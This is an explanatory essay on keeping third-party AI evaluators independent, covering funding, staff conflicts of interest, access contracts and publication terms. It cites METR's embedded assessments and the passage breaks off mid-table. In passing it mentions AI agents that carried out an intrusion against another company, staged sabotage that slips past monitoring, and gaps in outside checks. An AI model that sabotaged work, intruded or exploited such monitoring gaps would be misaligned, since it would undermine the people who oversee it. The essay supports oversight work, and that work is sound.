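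1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

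Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The table compares the two groups. The rows on particles cover soot and dust in boiler smoke.

| Measure | Plant hired its auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
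| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants had reported 93 percent of them as within the particle limit, but 59 percent of the re-checks were over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones might have looked odd. The reform did not end this entirely, since auditors at the plants it covered still reported too many narrow passes.

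Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors, a moderate reduction given how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This was because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300.

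The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not randomly assigned.

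### How far the trial applies to AI

The comparison within firms is the most useful result for AI. It suggests that vetting evaluators carefully is not enough, because the same people may report differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone checks. Gujarat's certification and rotation rules also failed while plants could still choose their auditors, which is a reason to doubt any AI scheme that relies on accreditation alone.

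Random assignment is harder with few evaluators. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a few teams may be able to assess a particular AI risk. A draw among three teams would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient, but the developer could try to stay on good terms with all three. Evaluators who work inside a developer also need time to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about the firms they audit. For AI, a fixed term of two or three years that the developer could not shorten or renew would be sensible.

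Having a second team re-check an evaluation works when both teams can measure the same thing, such as how many staged acts of sabotage a monitoring system misses. It doesn't work for a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team on such judgments would be a mistake, because two teams using the same weak test would reach the same wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a gentler equivalent of re-checks, in which companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public studies of how good the audits are. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

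The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit audits and penalized heavy pollution. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. A frontier developer can often refuse an assigned evaluator it dislikes, and may face no penalty for bad findings. More honest reports would still help customers and legislators, but the trial gives no reason to expect developers to become safer unless ignoring the findings has consequences.

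### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a common AI Assessment Fund, rather than individual developers, select and pay assessors. Frontier companies would pay into the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with input from industry and civil society. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to stop assessing that company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

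Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, which gives:

- 0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
- 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The fund would grow with the industry's spending. Suppose four companies spent $220 billion, $205 billion, $170 billion and $145 billion on general-purpose AI in a year. At the same rate, they would owe $110 million, $102.5 million, $85 million and $72.5 million, or $370 million together. The smallest contribution would slightly exceed the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months.

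A charge based on total capital spending would overcharge companies whose total includes things like warehouses. Developers that rent their computing power would owe very little, because rent usually counts as an operating cost. The charge would therefore fall largely on the companies that own the data centers. Charging developers for the computing power they use, owned or rented, would fit the purpose better.

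A pooled fund would prevent a developer from rewarding or punishing its own evaluator, but evaluators would still depend on the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the first money come from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies the fund would assess. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes its member firms as using outside assessments "where appropriate", which does not commit them to accepting whichever assessor a fund sends. If contributions are voluntary, a company can also leave the fund after a bad report. Fixing contributions for several years and having a board that the contributors do not control would reduce both problems.

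Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. The association also insured the boilers, so its members had a financial reason to want strict inspections. AI companies that paid into an assessment fund would lack that reason, because they would not have to cover one another's losses. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurance and liability law will eventually create a similar incentive, though they admit global AI risks are difficult to insure.

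### Questions to ask about an evaluator's funding

Evaluators have started to write common rules. Kalkar and colleagues cite a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025). Its authors include staff of METR and of Transluce, another evaluator. They know the pressures of the work, but have little reason to write rules that would disqualify their own organizations. Minimum conditions are also only a floor. An evaluator that claims to meet AEF-1 should still publish its contract's payment terms and say how much it depends on each developer, so that readers can answer these questions:

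- What share of the evaluator's income over the past three years came from the developer, counting consulting, product sales and free tokens at list price?
- Does any payment depend on the findings, or on the developer's approval of the report?
- When does the contract or grant come up for renewal, and who decides?
- Who chose the evaluator, and did the developer approach others first?
- If the funding stopped tomorrow, could the evaluator afford to finish the work and publish it?
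- Who are the largest donors, what do they believe about AI risk, and do they own shares in AI companies?
- Does anyone repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests, and who pays for that?

Larch would do badly on this list because 60 percent of its income comes from Corvane and its contract is due for renewal a month after its report. It may not be able to find other clients quickly, but it can change the terms of the contract. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would be paid upfront. Larch could ask for its whole fee before testing begins, and for a three-year contract that Corvane cannot cancel because of a finding. It would still want Corvane to renew after the third year, so it should state in its report that 60 percent of its income comes from Corvane.

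## Checking evaluators' staff for shareholdings, friendships and job prospects

A nonprofit evaluator that refuses AI companies' money, as METR does, may still employ people with personal reasons to be lenient with a developer. A tester may own shares in the developer, have worked there, live with a current employee, or hope to work there soon. Such ties are common in a field this small.

### Shares

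An evaluator who owns shares in the company she assesses loses money if her report damages the company. This can bias even an honest evaluator. Most findings leave room for judgment, such as whether a gap in monitoring is "serious", and she may settle every doubtful point in the company's favor without noticing.

The usual remedy is divestment, either by selling the shares or giving them away. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would enforce this only for lead auditors, who should own no direct equity in the audited company. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Apollo Research is stricter and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation, whatever their role.

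Any such rule has to define a financial interest. If Corvane makes up 3 percent of an index fund, a tester with $100,000 in the fund has $3,000 in Corvane, and a 10 percent fall in Corvane's share price costs her $300. Nobody is likely to soften a report for that. A partner's shares matter much more. ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy* requires staff of the US health nonprofit to disclose the holdings of spouses, domestic partners and dependent children. Without such a clause, a tester could comply with a ban by transferring her shares to her husband.

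Brundage and colleagues point out that former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares at short notice. The company usually decides when they may sell and to whom, so a former employee may have to wait for the next buyback. She may also break insider-trading law if she sells after seeing confidential information about the company. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, bans its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. A ban like this stops people from profiting from what they learn, but it also stops an evaluator who already owns shares from selling them. Evaluators should therefore sell before they get access to confidential information. A promise to give the shares to charity helps less than it seems to, because the owner will still want the charity to get more money.

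### Past and future employers

A former employee may feel loyal to her old company or resent it, and she may have to judge a system she helped to build. She also knows its weak points, which is why evaluators hire people like her. US rules let an accounting firm hire a client's former employee, but she may not help audit any period in which she worked for the client. A similar rule for AI would stop a former member of Corvane's monitoring team from assessing the monitoring she worked on, but would still let her test whether Corvane's models help people make pathogens.

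*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies a gap in the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard, which is that its checklist doesn't cover recent jobs. Evaluators disclose whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no. The paper's example is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's May 2026 report on several developers, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not show the earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and evaluators could easily adopt the same period, since disclosing an old job takes one sentence.

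The checklist also omits future jobs. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Under a stricter rule for American accountants, an auditor who is considering a job with a client must tell her firm and leave the audit until she has turned the job down or stopped seeking it.

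The hope of a job can make a tester more or less critical of the company she assesses. Corvane's safety team may want to hire someone who finds eleven holes in its monitoring, which gives her a reason to search hard. But she may not want to embarrass her potential managers in public, so she might be tough in private meetings and mild in the published report.

A cooling-off period reduces the reward for pleasing a developer but does not remove it. Suppose Larch pays a tester $250,000 a year and Corvane would pay her $1 million. Over four years, she would earn $3 million more at Corvane. If she had to spend the first of those years at Larch, she would still earn $2.25 million more, which is a quarter less. She would lose more if Corvane filled the job in the meantime.

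Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets. A clause written for that purpose would stop the tester from joining Corvane's rivals, and Corvane could waive it. To protect her independence, a clause has to stop her from joining Corvane itself, and someone other than Corvane has to enforce it.

Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not as lead auditors. They admit that a lead auditor could end up leading in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

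### Friends, partners and shared offices

Few people want to call a close friend's work inadequate. If the evaluator's spouse or partner works for the company being assessed, the evaluator's household income may also be at stake. The usual remedy is recusal, meaning that the person takes no part in the assessment. Managers have to recuse themselves too. If the head of Larch is married to Corvane's head of safety, Larch's testers know that a harsh report would hurt their boss's spouse and that their boss decides their promotions. Someone else would have to supervise the assessment and review the testers' performance.

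Sharing an office with a developer can affect evaluators even if they have no close friends there. If they eat lunch with its staff every day, they hear the company's reasons for each shortcut and seldom hear objections. After some months, they may come to think its normal practice is reasonable.

Embedding evaluators in a company increases this risk. Anthropic gave METR's team equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments so that evaluators can keep up with rapid changes at the companies, but continuous assessments also give evaluators more time to befriend the companies' staff.

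Rotation limits how close evaluators' staff get to the developer's. The lead partner on the audit of a US listed company must hand over after five years and then stay off that audit for another five. Five years is a long time in AI, so evaluators should rotate their staff sooner, perhaps replacing half of an embedded team each year so that the other half can pass on what it knows. A colleague who never works at the developer could also review each draft.

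### How the rules compare

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. This lets METR judge each case individually, but an outsider cannot tell from the promise alone which ties would keep someone off an assessment. METR's fuller policy, published separately, may set fixed limits. Apollo's rule on financial interests is easier to apply, but its published norms do not mention friends, past jobs or job offers.

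| Who the rules cover | Shares in the assessed company | Past and future jobs | Family and friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (summary of its policy) | Mitigate where possible, disclose the rest | Same | Same |
| Apollo Research (published norms) | Anyone with a financial interest is off the evaluation | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Brundage and colleagues (proposal) | None held directly by lead auditors; others disclose | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Public registers of affiliations |
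| US auditors of listed companies | None held directly by the audit team, its superiors, or their spouses and dependents | Firm generally loses the audit if a team member takes a senior financial job at the client within a year | Firm loses the audit if a team member's close relative has an accounting or financial oversight job at the client |
| US federal bank examiners | Generally none in banks their agency supervises | Senior examiners may not join a bank they oversaw for one year | No work on matters that affect a spouse's or minor child's finances |

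Bank examiners can also face harsher penalties than employees of METR and Apollo. An examiner who knowingly works on a matter in which she has a financial interest, or which affects a company she is negotiating with for a job, can face criminal charges. METR and Apollo enforce their own rules, and the worst an employee can normally expect for breaking them is to lose her job.

### Would METR pass as a financial auditor?

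Gyges thinks METR would fail the test for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that people would generally consider an accountant conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing, and that the managers of the two firms should not have such a history either. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

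Gyges also describes ties at a more senior level. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving.

The comparison with accountants is fair, but it is less conclusive than Gyges suggests. The specific bans for US auditors mostly concern money, jobs and family. Friendships and past relationships fall under a general test of whether a reasonable investor would doubt the auditor's impartiality. The answer would depend on who has the ties, how close they are, and whether those people work on the assessment. METR's disclosure does not include these details. Gyges is probably right about some staff, but has not shown that the whole organization should be disqualified.

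METR could reply that it is not an auditor, but this is less convincing now that it publishes reviews of companies' risk reports and has a team inside Anthropic. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits, describing it as informal pilots or research collaborations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. If Anthropic wants its evaluators to have the credibility of bank supervisors, readers can reasonably expect similar conflict-of-interest rules.

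A better reply is that experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding everyone with equity in a frontier developer could leave too few auditors. The Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, faced a similar shortage. The fund expected to make many grants to people its members already knew, according to *Request for Feedback*, its draft conflict of interest policy. It decided that few conflicts should block a grant or require a member to withdraw completely, and tried to compensate by disclosing conflicts generously. But evaluators need stricter rules than grantmakers, because a biased safety report can mislead everyone who relies on it, while a biased grant mainly wastes a donor's money.

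The shortage is a good argument against a blanket ban but not against recusal. Suppose 60 people could lead an evaluation of Corvane's monitoring. Forty of them own shares in at least one frontier developer, but only 12 own shares in Corvane, and another eight have a partner or close friend there. A ban on owning shares in any frontier developer would leave 20 candidates, while recusing only the people with close ties to Corvane would leave 40. Even recusal may be hard to arrange in a small organization, and Gyges puts METR's staff at only about 35. But METR could borrow people from other evaluators, and not everyone on a team needs experience at a frontier developer.

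Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. METR should do this, because the review would cost little compared with its budget and would replace a general statement about social ties with specific findings.

### What disclosure can and cannot handle

Disclosure works for weak ties, such as a job that ended three years ago or an acquaintance in another department. Readers who know of the tie can look more closely at the findings it might affect and check them against the published evidence.

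Disclosure does not work when an evaluator has a large direct shareholding in the company, is in job talks with it, or has a partner whose own work is under assessment. Suppose a report calls Corvane's monitoring "in need of improvement" and discloses that the author is negotiating for a job there. Readers cannot tell whether she would otherwise have written "inadequate", so the author should have left the assessment.

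Evaluators' personal ties matter more when readers cannot see the evidence. Readers of METR's October 2026 assessment had to rely heavily on the evaluators' judgment because of Anthropic's redactions. An evaluator who expects large redactions should use stricter recusal rules than one who can publish all the data.

Friendships are awkward to disclose. A statement that "some staff" have friends at AI companies is too vague to be useful, but a public list of who is dating whom would be an unreasonable invasion of privacy. Staff could instead describe their ties in confidence to an outside reviewer, who would decide on recusals. The evaluator's report could then state how many people the reviewer removed from the assessment and how many stayed on despite a tie.

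### A hard case: shares in a rival

Mara worked as a researcher at Corvane for four years and left 18 months ago. She still has $3 million of vested equity, meaning shares she has already earned. Corvane is private and will not let former employees sell their shares for another ten months. Larch hires Mara and wants her to lead an evaluation of Pellam, Corvane's main rival.

Most of the AI rules would let Mara do it. Apollo's recusal rule and the ban proposed by Brundage and colleagues concern shares in the company under evaluation, although Brundage and colleagues would also require her to disclose indirect conflicts. AEF-1's question about employment would not flag her either, because she has left Corvane.

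Bak-Coleman cites the conflict-of-interest rules that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have for panels that write treatment guidelines. Under these rules, a panelist's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

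A whole firm can have a similar conflict. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that, if Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement because of it.

Mara's $3 million in Corvane shares could bias her for or against Pellam. If a damning report on Pellam sent customers to Corvane and raised Corvane's value by 2 percent, she would gain $60,000. If the report instead made customers and legislators afraid of frontier AI in general, and Corvane lost 5 percent, she would lose $150,000. Disclosing the shares would help readers very little, since they would not know which way to correct for the bias. Pellam could also reasonably object to showing an unreleased model to someone with so much invested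 in its competitor.

She may also think that Corvane's way of monitoring AI agents is the normal one and mark Pellam down for doing it differently. If she signed a contract that forbids her to criticize Corvane, she cannot make a fair comparison in public. Corvane controls when she can sell her shares, so she has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

Larch should appoint someone else to lead the evaluation. Mara can still design the staged acts of sabotage and explain how such monitoring systems tend to fail. A colleague without shares in either company should grade the results and write the conclusions. The report should disclose Mara's former job, the approximate value of her shares and exactly what she did. If nobody else at Larch can lead the work, Larch should borrow a lead evaluator from another organization or turn the job down.

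Mara could lead a later evaluation of Pellam if she sells all her shares in ten months. She should take legal advice before selling, because by then she may know things about Pellam's unreleased models that affect Corvane's value.

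## Securing access that the company cannot take back

An evaluator who owns no shares in a developer and has no friends there can still report only on what the developer lets her see. The developer can limit the tests she runs, and it chooses which evaluators to admit and how much to tell them about how it trained and monitors the model. Where no law requires an assessment, it can also decline to invite back an evaluator who criticizes it.

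Developers seldom need to threaten to withdraw access, because evaluators already have that risk in mind. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has an unusually frank footnote about this. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

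METR takes no money from AI companies, so stricter funding rules would not have removed the pressure to soften findings to keep access. This pressure may also be harder to resist than the wish to keep a contract. An evaluator who softens a sentence to protect her employer's income probably knows that she shouldn't, but she may believe she is serving the public if she does it so that the next investigation can go ahead.

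Evaluators also have some leverage, because a developer that wants a credible report needs them to confirm that they had enough access. When METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more. But this leverage only works with developers that care whether readers believe the report.

### From a few days of testing to a desk in the office

Evaluators had little access to models before release in 2023 and 2024. METR (called ARC Evals until December 2023) did its early work with developers under non-disclosure agreements and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Some people at METR thought developers' unwillingness to share access limited METR's work more than a lack of staff or expertise did. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said it did not claim to be an auditor or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

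Access improved in 2025, but unevenly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same year, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

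Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it, and how much time they have. They use the first two to define three access levels, which they link to the European Union's requirement that evaluators get "appropriate" access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
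| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 (white-box) | Examine all the internals and retrain the model for tests | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

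These levels cover only tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, while the audit levels of Brundage and colleagues also cover how the company is run. Even for a model test, a high level is not enough if the evaluator has too little time. Larch might learn less from four days of white-box access than from a month of black-box access, because in four days it could not design its own tests, fix the ones that break and run them again. Evaluators' time with a model before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

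Evaluators also need the version of the model they tested to stay available. If Corvane replaces its model a week after the tests and withdraws the old one, nobody can repeat Larch's work, and Corvane can dismiss any criticism as out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend continued access to the same model partly for this reason.

Developers have reason to be cautious about access, because an evaluator can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it produces, and a version that never refuses requests would be useful to a criminal. Software that lets evaluators run some of the deeper analyses without receiving the model itself would reduce both risks. More access also benefits the developer, since evaluators with enough time and context are less likely to mistake a safe model for a dangerous one.

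### What to put in the contract

Corvane could withdraw Larch's AL3 access overnight. Larch needs terms that stop Corvane from narrowing or ending the assessment once the findings look bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes many of these terms. Charnock wrote it with a partly different group, and GovAI, an AI governance research organization, published it in September 2026.

The central term is parity. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Parity is better than a list of systems, which goes out of date whenever the company changes its tools. It is also easy to check, because Larch's tester can ask the employee at the next desk what he can open. The contract should name the jobs used for comparison, or Corvane could choose a junior team with very little access.

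Parity should extend to people and documents as well as computer systems. For example, an evaluator who sees only a written policy that staff review every alarm within an hour would not know to ask about delays. The logs may show that reviews often take a day, and the engineer on duty may explain that nobody reads the alarms at weekends.

No contract can anticipate everything an evaluator will need. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. If Corvane says it is withholding some logs because they contain customers' names, for example, Larch can ask for copies without the names. The contract should also set a deadline for answers, because never answering a request has the same effect as refusing it. Larch could then publish how many requests it made, how many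 Corvane refused and how long the answers took, without revealing any secrets.

The contract should also state which events trigger a new assessment. If Corvane decides each time, it could choose to call Larch in only when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capabilities, new tools or permissions for AI agents, changes to how the company monitors them, serious incidents, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. A model's release is too late to be the only trigger, because companies use their models internally first, and METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

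Most triggers are visible only inside the company, so Larch relies on Corvane to notice the event, admit that it counts and report it. Precise wording helps because "any change that leaves a group of agents unmonitored for more than 24 hours" is harder to dispute than "a significant change to monitoring". Charnock and colleagues would let the developer and evaluator decide together whether an event calls for a new review. Larch should ask for the final decision, because otherwise Corvane could block the review by disagreeing.

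An assessment can run for a fixed period, for a flexible period, or continuously. A fixed period is easy to plan, but it ends on the agreed day even if the evaluators have just found something worrying. A flexible period ends when the evaluators have completed specified tests or gathered enough evidence, usually with a maximum length to limit costs. In a continuous assessment, evaluators stay at the company and watch its systems change.

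Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, which would avoid the gaps between periodic visits. If evaluators visit for three weeks in every 13, a safeguard that breaks the day after they leave goes unchecked by outsiders for ten weeks. If it breaks at a random time, the average wait for an outside check is nearly four weeks. A frontier developer may have put a new model into use by then.

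### Limits on revocation

Developers need to be able to cut off access quickly if someone steals an evaluator's laptop or an evaluator looks at systems outside the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues list fast revocation among the security measures that should make developers comfortable with sharing more. But Corvane could use the same power to punish Larch for an unwelcome draft. A contract can keep the security measure and make the punishment harder:

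1. Corvane may suspend access only for listed security reasons, which it must give in writing.
2. A suspension applies to the person or account concerned, and Larch may send a replacement.
3. The suspension lapses after five working days unless an arbitrator, chosen in advance by both sides, extends it.
4. If Corvane wants to end the assessment for any other reason, it must give six months' notice and maintain full access during that time.
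5. Larch may announce that its access has ended, and when.

The notice period matters most, because Corvane gains little from expelling Larch over a draft if Larch can keep working for another six months and then publish.

Even so, Corvane controls the building and the computers, and could lock Larch out and pay damages. Inspectors in other industries have a stronger position. Charnock and colleagues point out that an American slaughterhouse may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so a company that threw out the inspector would have to stop work. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. An AI developer that expels a voluntary evaluator can usually keep operating. Irrevocable access therefore requires a law, because a contract can only make withdrawal slow, public and expensive.

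### Two early placements

In March 2026 METR tried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The employee had far deeper access than an outside tester, but only for a fixed period and on a narrow subject. The two organizations had agreed to a single assessment and only tentatively planned a follow-up, so METR had no assurance that it could return to check whether fixes had worked.

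The investigation at OpenAI that summer started with even tighter limits. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, under contract to METR, were to spend two days on site.

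They ended up spending six days there because OpenAI invited them back twice in August. At first they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 records from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board involved. OpenAI also raised the limit on their use of its models for analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

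The investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so having the same access as those researchers did not help. Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it prevents anyone from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. A contract for investigating incidents should require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators query it in a secure setting, even if ordinary staff cannot.

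A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and objected that the company was taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and thought the law should perhaps require it after severe incidents. This criticism is too harsh on OpenAI's conduct, since the company gave the investigators three times as many days as it had promised and much better data. But it is fair about the investigators' rights, because they would have had to write their report from the smaller, hand-picked set of records if OpenAI had not invited them back.

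### The pledges of autumn 2026

After these placements, the heads of both companies promised evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised in a post on X to give independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

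On October 15, Anthropic announced that a six-member METR team had started work under these terms. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). That encouragement may help evaluators more than some of the permissions do, because they can only request a document if they know it exists. OpenAI followed in November with the four-month pilot that involves Apollo Research.

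Anthropic and OpenAI can each withdraw promises they made unilaterally. A new chief executive might do so, or the current one might under pressure from investors or after an embarrassing report. Withdrawing would bring bad publicity, which is a real deterrent while rivals are making similar promises, but a weaker one if a rival drops out first. METR or Apollo could enforce access only if their contracts gave them a right to it. Anyone who plans to rely on their reports should ask them how much notice the developer must give and on what grounds it can end the arrangement.

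The companies could also keep their promises and still get rid of a critic. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. It is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, another evaluator, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators benefits the public because they have different skills and can check one another. But a developer with several evaluators can let one contract lapse and still truthfully say that it works with independent evaluators. A pledge would protect METR's independence better if it guaranteed METR access for a set number of years.

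A developer can also weaken an assessment without ending it. It can answer requests slowly, or its staff can move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators cannot see. Good access doesn't guarantee an informative report either, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

### Does long residence breed loyalty?

Evaluators learn more the longer they stay. They get to know the systems, notice what has changed since last month and can check whether the company has fixed what it said it would. Employees who are guarded during a three-week visit will probably find it hard to stay guarded for a year. When something goes wrong, the evaluators can start work that day, without first negotiating a contract.

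But the friendships and habits that come with a shared office may also make them more lenient. A variant of the example with 1,000 models gives an idea of how lenient they would have to become to cancel out the benefit. Suppose a visiting team catches half of all flaws and reports every one candidly. A resident team catches 80 percent, but turns some of its adverse findings into clean reports. Its clean reports are more reliable than the visitors' as long as it does this to fewer than three in eight of its findings:

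- Visiting team: misses 50 percent of flaws
- Resident team: misses 20 percent and softens 0.375 × 80 = 30 percent, which also makes 50 percent

Softening three findings in eight would be a scandal, so on these numbers residence is clearly worthwhile. The resident team also tells the developer in private about all the flaws it catches, including those it plays down in public. But the calculation overstates the case for residence in two ways. Evaluators are most tempted to soften the findings that would hurt their hosts most, so the flaws they play down may be the worst ones. They may also stop noticing problems they have grown used to, in which case the share of flaws they catch would fall below 80 percent over time.

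A long stay also gives the developer more leverage over the evaluator. After two years at Corvane, Larch's team would know Corvane's systems better than any other outsiders, but much of that knowledge would be useless elsewhere. Larch would therefore lose far more by being expelled then than in the first month. This makes limits on the developer's power to revoke access more important for a continuous assessment than for a short visit, even though each lost day matters more in a short visit.

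To keep a resident team independent, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews by coworkers based elsewhere. Larch could go further by having its resident team gather the evidence and people outside Corvane draw the conclusions. It could also have a second organization visit for three weeks each year, with the same access, and write its own report before reading Larch's. Because the visitors have less time, they can be expected to find less than the residents. If they find serious problems that the residents missed or understated, Larch should replace its team.

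## Agreeing what may be published and what may be cut

Even after a year inside a developer, evaluators can tell the public what they found only if their contract allows it, and the two sides normally sign that contract before they know whether the findings will be embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues sort the options by how much the public can read: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Who controls the text matters at least as much as its length. A one-page summary may deserve more trust than a detailed report if the developer had the power to block only the report.

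### Five kinds of terms

In the earlier example, Larch found that Corvane's monitoring missed eleven of thirty staged acts of sabotage. The table shows how this finding might reach the public under five kinds of terms, starting with those least favorable to the evaluator.

| Terms | What the public might read | What readers can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | "Outside experts tested our monitoring", in Corvane's own announcement | Some kind of test probably took place |
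| Developer approval | "The monitoring has room for improvement" | Corvane preferred this text to no report |
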